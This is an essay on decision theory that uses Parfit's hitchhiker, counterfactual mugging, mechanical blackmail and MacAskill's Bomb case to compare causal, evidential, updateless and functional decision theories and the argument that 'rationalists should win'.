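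A hitchhiker who pays the driver has already been rescued. Her $1,000 buys nothing more, but she is alive because she is someone who pays. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent whom Omega asks for money has received nothing and never will. She would have received $1 million only if the coin had landed tails, and she knows that it didn't.

Someone might therefore pay the driver and refuse Omega. A defender of UDT can object that this is arbitrary, since both agents know which possibility came true, and anyone who takes the coin as settled should take the rescue as settled too. But there is a principled difference between the cases, because the rescue depended on what the traveller would do, while the coin didn't depend on anything about the agent. TDT draws this distinction on the second of the two calculations described earlier. So the hitchhiker supports a weaker principle than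 full updatelessness, namely that an agent shouldn't hold fixed an observation that depended on her own choice.

### A driver who is never wrong

If the driver never makes a mistake, no one who would refuse to pay ever reaches town. An evidential theorist at the cash machine therefore cannot compare paying with refusing, because the probability of anything given "I am in town and I refuse" is undefined when that combination has probability zero. A causal theorist can still calculate that refusing would save $1,000, but acting on that calculation would contradict the assumption that the driver never makes a mistake.

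MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for transparent boxes. In some versions, the predictor fills box B if and only if they predict that the agent will take only B, whatever she sees. An agent can defeat this predictor by following the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". If B is full, she takes both boxes, and if it is empty, she takes only B, so every prediction is false. Meacham dealt with this by barring such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to say that a prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, not on her act. The predictor then asks what she would do if she saw a full box, which has an answer even if she never sees one.

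The hitchhiker's driver already asks a question of this kind when he considers what the traveller would do if she reached town. In Dai's format, "in town" is an input, and S returns an output for it whether or not the traveller gets there. If the driver predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth zero. Both values make sense even though a traveller who would refuse never reaches town.

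On a stranger reading, the traveller can't treat "I am in town" as proof that she is. If the driver predicts her by simulating her thoughts, the simulated traveller also seems to find herself in town, and whether she pays decides whether the real one gets there. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2010, describes the core of Dai's idea similarly, saying that an agent who can't tell two situations apart can act as if there were no fact about which she is in. This works well for a driver who simulates the traveller but is less convincing for one who reads her blushes, since reading a blush doesn't create a simulated traveller who thinks she is in town.

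### Which prior?

An updateless agent judges policies by the probabilities she had before her observations, and it isn't obvious how far back she should go. A commenter on Dai's post suggests programming an AI to do what its creator would have wanted, given what the creator expected when writing the code. But the creator can be wrong, and an agent who never updates those starting probabilities can keep acting on a mistake after she has discovered it.

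Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. It asks for $1,000 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid on odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has a high expected value. She then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. Under UDT, she still pays if she uses her earlier probabilities, even though the even case is now known to be mathematically impossible, but she keeps her money if she starts from probabilities that already include the calculation. Dai's algorithm has no rule for choosing between these starting points.

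The hitchhiker is much less exposed to this problem. Paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, so travellers with very different starting beliefs about drivers would agree on it. She can still ask why she should act on her earlier point of view at all. Dai's algorithm assigns value to the histories of whole worlds, which leaves no obvious place for a preference such as "I want things to go well for me, here, now that I'm safe". In 2023 Dai himself observed that people do seem to have such preferences and that UDT in effect rules them out by assumption, and he said he was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track.

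## Does doing better make paying rational? The slogan "rationalists should win"

Supporters of TDT, UDT and FDT usually argue that a traveller who is safe in town should act on the point of view she had in the desert, because travellers who do so nearly always live, while the others nearly always die. Parfit knew that trustworthy people get rides, but still thought that paying was irrational for the self-interested man. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that a way of deciding is rational if the people who use it do better than everyone else.

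### Winning and envy

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, stated that premise as "Rational agents should WIN." By 2009 he was quoting it as "Rationalists should win". He meant it as a warning against taking comfort in one's own reasonableness while continuing to lose. He did not mean that a rational strategy is certain to succeed, or that rational people are selfish or short-sighted, since someone who cares about others wins by getting what she wants for them. In the 2009 post he said he might have to drop the slogan because it conveyed something he hadn't intended.

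Causal theorists had been answering a version of this challenge since 1978, when Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave as millionaires, unlike people who take both. Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. They added that the taunt would also favour leaving the extra $1,000 when the million is in plain view, which they found absurd. Leaving the $1,000 in that case has the same structure as paying the driver, so on their view the rescued traveller who pays is also irrational.

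In 1999 James Joyce, a causal theorist, had a character called Rachel give this reply. Rachel takes the $1,000 and stays poor, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel explains that the psychologist who made the predictions knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She admits she would like to be Irene's type. But in a passage that *Timeless Decision Theory* quotes, Joyce writes that "she is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

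Yudkowsky thinks this distinction fails, and his advice in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* is "Just do the act you envy." Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist rewarded genes. But Irene has better options only because of what she would choose, and Rachel could choose the same.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky turned the complaint into a test, reflective consistency, which a decision method passes if its user never wishes to have a different one. Rachel's method fails, and so does that of a causal theorist who expects to meet the driver. Yudkowsky claims only that users of causal decision theory will wish for another method in some realistic problems, and says he has not shown that the theory is irrational. The test is also easy to pass for a bad reason, since an agent who valued her own method above any possible payoff would never want to change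 it.

Regret can be misleading as a sign of irrationality. Pruss (2025) imagines a predictor, only slightly better than chance, who puts $1,000 in whichever of two closed boxes they think the agent won't take. Once the agent has decided on a box, she will think the other is more likely to hold the money and regret her decision. She would regret either choice, so her regret can't show that she chose badly. This objection doesn't apply to Rachel's envy, because Irene's choice is correlated with being rich, while neither choice is in Pruss's case.

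### A driver with no grudge

In their reply, Gibbard and Harper treat the predictor as someone who has set out to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky agrees that some imaginary predictors are unfair. One might hate the followers of a certain theory and leave their boxes empty whatever they would choose. Another might reward only people who pick an option because it comes first alphabetically.

*Timeless Decision Theory* separates such cases from Newcomb's problem by distinguishing two classes of problem. In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what she has actually done. In a decision-determined problem, it may also depend on what she will do or would do, but still not on her genes, her name or how she reaches her decision. Causal decision theory can't be beaten on action-determined problems, but on decision-determined problems it loses to an agent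 who works out which decision goes with the best outcome and makes it.

A record of who did well is not enough to show that a problem is decision-determined. In Yudkowsky's example, vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day, but so far only people with the first genotype have taken it. People who took A have therefore done better, yet someone with the second genotype who knows all this should take B. Likewise, in the desert, the fact that payers live and refusers die matters to the argument only because of how the driver decides whom to rescue.

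A causal theorist can still object that we make decisions to bring about their effects, and that rewarding people for predicted decisions is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky uses the hitchhiker to answer this. His driver, who spends $20 to earn $100, has no opinion about rationality. She could think of travellers as sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when removed from the desert. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, since people with their own aims constantly try to predict one another. But it doesn't yet show that the traveller should judge her act in town by what the driver foresaw.

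Yudkowsky concedes that the hitchhiker is not purely decision-determined. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. But he argues that any influence of disposition, even a dependence of 0.0001, makes causal decision theory miscalculate. Often the miscalculation wouldn't change the choice. If being a payer raised the traveller's chance of rescue by 0.0001, that would be worth $100 to her, but it would cost her $1,000 whenever a driver took her. She would do better to refuse unless drivers took fewer than one payer in ten. Yudkowsky's point makes more practical difference when the choice is one of degree, such as how much money to invest.

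Perhaps real drivers go by reputation, which would give even a causal theorist a reason to pay. Yudkowsky accepts this for a driver who looks only at past conduct, but a driver who also notices a stammer is responding to more than reputation. The reputational reason to pay also disappears if everyone knows that the number of rides has some upper limit. On the last ride she will ever need, the traveller has no reputation left to protect, so she will refuse to pay, and a driver who knows this leaves her behind. She then has no reason to pay on the ride before that, and so on back to the first.

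### Three arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments, stated for the transparent Newcomb problem but meant for the hitchhiker as well. The first concerns precommitment. Causal and evidential theorists would both bind themselves in advance if they could, and if that is rational, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. An FDT agent needs no binding device and no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas causal decision theory advises its users to adopt a different method for future problems. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that it does and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Parfit rejected the step from "bind yourself" to "act as if bound", so the argument will do little to persuade anyone who agrees with him.

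The next argument, about the value of information, is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential theorist who would buy a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes breaks this rule. Likewise, she would agree to pay the driver if she had to decide without knowing whether she had reached town. This is a serious problem for evidential decision theory, but not for causal decision theory here, because a causal theorist refuses to pay the driver with or without the blindfold and would pay nothing for it.

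Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from a third, that FDT's followers gain more utility. They point out that theorists of every school would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They add that it would be odd if loving parents had to hide the textbook that contained the correct theory. A follower of Parfit could reply that it isn't so odd, since a parent can want a child to have a character that will sometimes lead her to act irrationally.

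No theory wins everywhere, because anyone can invent a problem that rewards only the followers of some rival. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem that FDT loses, but they admit that they can't define fairness formally. For example, they describe a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent. The payoffs depend only on what the players do, yet that agent always loses and others may win. Intuitively, a fair version would compare each player with a copy of herself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning the first game into the second.

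Schwarz thinks the definition of fairness is tailored to FDT. A causal theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. An evidential theorist can read "depends" in an evidential sense and conclude that her own theory does better. Schwarz has a point, because until someone defines fairness without assuming which kind of dependence matters, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem partly restates the view it is supposed to support.

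### Who counts as doing better?

Suppose that a hundred payers and a hundred refusers meet drivers who are right 99% of the time. Ninety-nine payers and one refuser reach town. Among these survivors, the refuser has done best, by $1,000. But if we count everyone who started in the desert, the payers have $98,901,000 in total and the refusers have $1,000,000.

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish causal theorists on the second kind of count. He prefers a test closer to the first kind. It compares the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Causal decision theory generally does better on that test, though Schwarz acknowledges that he can't prove it is the right test. The test's weakness is that it leaves out the ninety-nine refusers who died, since they never faced the choice in town.

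He adds that another way to build people who get rescued is to change what they care about. A causal decision theorist who would mind cheating her rescuer more than losing $1,000 will pay, and the driver can see that she will. The hitchhiker story assumes the hitchhiker has no such feelings, but real people have them, and evolution may have favoured them. So if trustworthy people prosper, that is not good evidence that they follow FDT.

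Noah Topper tried to compare the theories more directly in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, where he had FDT compete against other theories in a simulation. He reported that it also performs well in classic problems from game theory. Topper assumes that the best theory is whichever maximises utility most effectively. His simulation can show which theory would spread in a given environment, but not whether spreading is the right test of a theory.

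Schwarz's case Procreation is meant to show that FDT does worse even by its own standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal theorist who has none.

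If the causal theorist's father also followed causal decision theory and faced the same choice, he had no children, so the son isn't there to enjoy a better life. If the father followed FDT, the son benefits from a rule that he doesn't follow himself. This is the problem of the copied player again, and it makes Procreation a poor way to compare how well each theory's followers do. The case is more troubling as an objection to FDT's advice, because a man who follows it makes himself miserable for the sake of his own birth, which has already happened.

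### Refusing a blackmailer whose letter has come

The rule that requires the traveller to pay can forbid paying in other cases. In a case Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that sends the victim a letter and then publishes the information unless the victim sends $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

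Under both causal and evidential decision theory, a victim who has received the letter should pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. An FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who never makes mistakes leaves the agent alone.

Now suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Those who would pay always get the letter and lose $1,000. Those who would refuse lose $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000). An FDT agent therefore refuses even after the letter comes, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose the million. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which would raise the average cost to $1,100.

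The recommendation is much harder to accept in the blackmail case than in the desert. Being a payer is worth $979,010 on average to the traveller, and paying costs her $1,000, whereas being a refuser is worth only $100 on average to the blackmailer's victim, and refusing costs her $999,000.

Schwarz makes the blackmail case harder still by reducing the demand to a single dollar, where refusing means ruin and there are no future blackmailers to deter. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." But once the hitchhiker has reached town, being left in the desert isn't on the table either. Schwarz is consistent, since he also thinks one should take both transparent boxes, but someone who would pay the driver needs a different reason for paying the blackmailer.

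### Bomb

Will MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is the best known of these cases. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. According to FDT, the woman should take Left.

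MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each option would give her should take the option that gives her the most.

FDT reaches its answer by comparing policies. Someone who would take Right loses $100 practically every time, while someone who would take Left burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise loses nothing. The second policy has the higher expected value unless burning is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Defenders of FDT compare the woman to a gambler who accepted very good odds and lost, since losing doesn't show that the bet was foolish. The comparison is imperfect because the woman can still take Right, while the gambler has nothing left to decide.

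*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem follows if the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure, and it treats Bomb as the same kind of problem. That explains why FDT gives this answer, but people who reject the answer will take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the rescued traveller should keep her money, because she is certain that she is in town and that paying will leave her $1,000 poorer. So nobody who thinks she should pay can accept the principle as MacAskill states it. The weaker idea that separated the driver's case from Omega's coin toss doesn't help either. That idea was that an agent shouldn't hold fixed an observation that depended on her own choice. The bomb depended on the woman's choice just as the rescue depended on the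 traveller's, so this idea also implies that the woman should take Left.

The two cases differ in an obvious way, since the traveller has already been rescued, which was the purpose of her policy, and now pays a small sum, while the woman gets nothing and dies. This may be why so many people would both pay the driver and take Right. Defenders of FDT can reply that expected utility already takes the size of the loss into account.

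### Acts and dispositions

MacAskill's wider complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear what they are evaluating. A theory can assess acts, characters or decision procedures, and the best procedure need not produce the best act on every occasion. He compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who has won but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. On this view, as on Parfit's, the fact that payers do better supports a claim about dispositions but doesn't show that the act of paying is rational.

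FDT's defenders object to judging the disposition and the act separately. A traveller can't follow the combined advice "be someone who pays, and don't pay", because if she refuses, she wasn't someone who pays. MacAskill's distinction doesn't require anyone to give that advice, since it allows separate verdicts on the disposition and the act. But the resulting theory still recommends becoming someone who pays while counting the payment as irrational.

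In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes accepting this. He suggests that people make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to bind themselves to do. A traveller who has made this commitment reaches the cash machine, wishes she could keep the $1,000, and pays out of loyalty to her past self. She can even call the payment irrational. In Schmied's version of Bomb, the committed agent weeps for a long time and then takes Left. He leaves open the empirical question of whether a real person could do so.

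Schmied names Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, as his closest academic predecessor. Meacham counts such acts as rational, whereas Schmied's proposal does not need to. Wei Dai objected to this in a comment on Schmied's post. He thought that the meaning of "rational" was worth fighting for, and that nobody should settle for forcing their future selves to be irrational before ruling out a theory on which one does what is rational at all times.

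The proposal also leaves a gap in the hitchhiker case. It explains why a traveller who made the commitment before she met the driver should keep it. But if she never made it and the driver took her by mistake, causal decision theory gives her no reason, once in town, to become loyal to a past self who made no sincere promise. Under FDT, she should still pay. Schmied does not regard commitment theory as the final answer either. In the series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he starts from it and defends the metaphysical claims he thinks the full theory needs.
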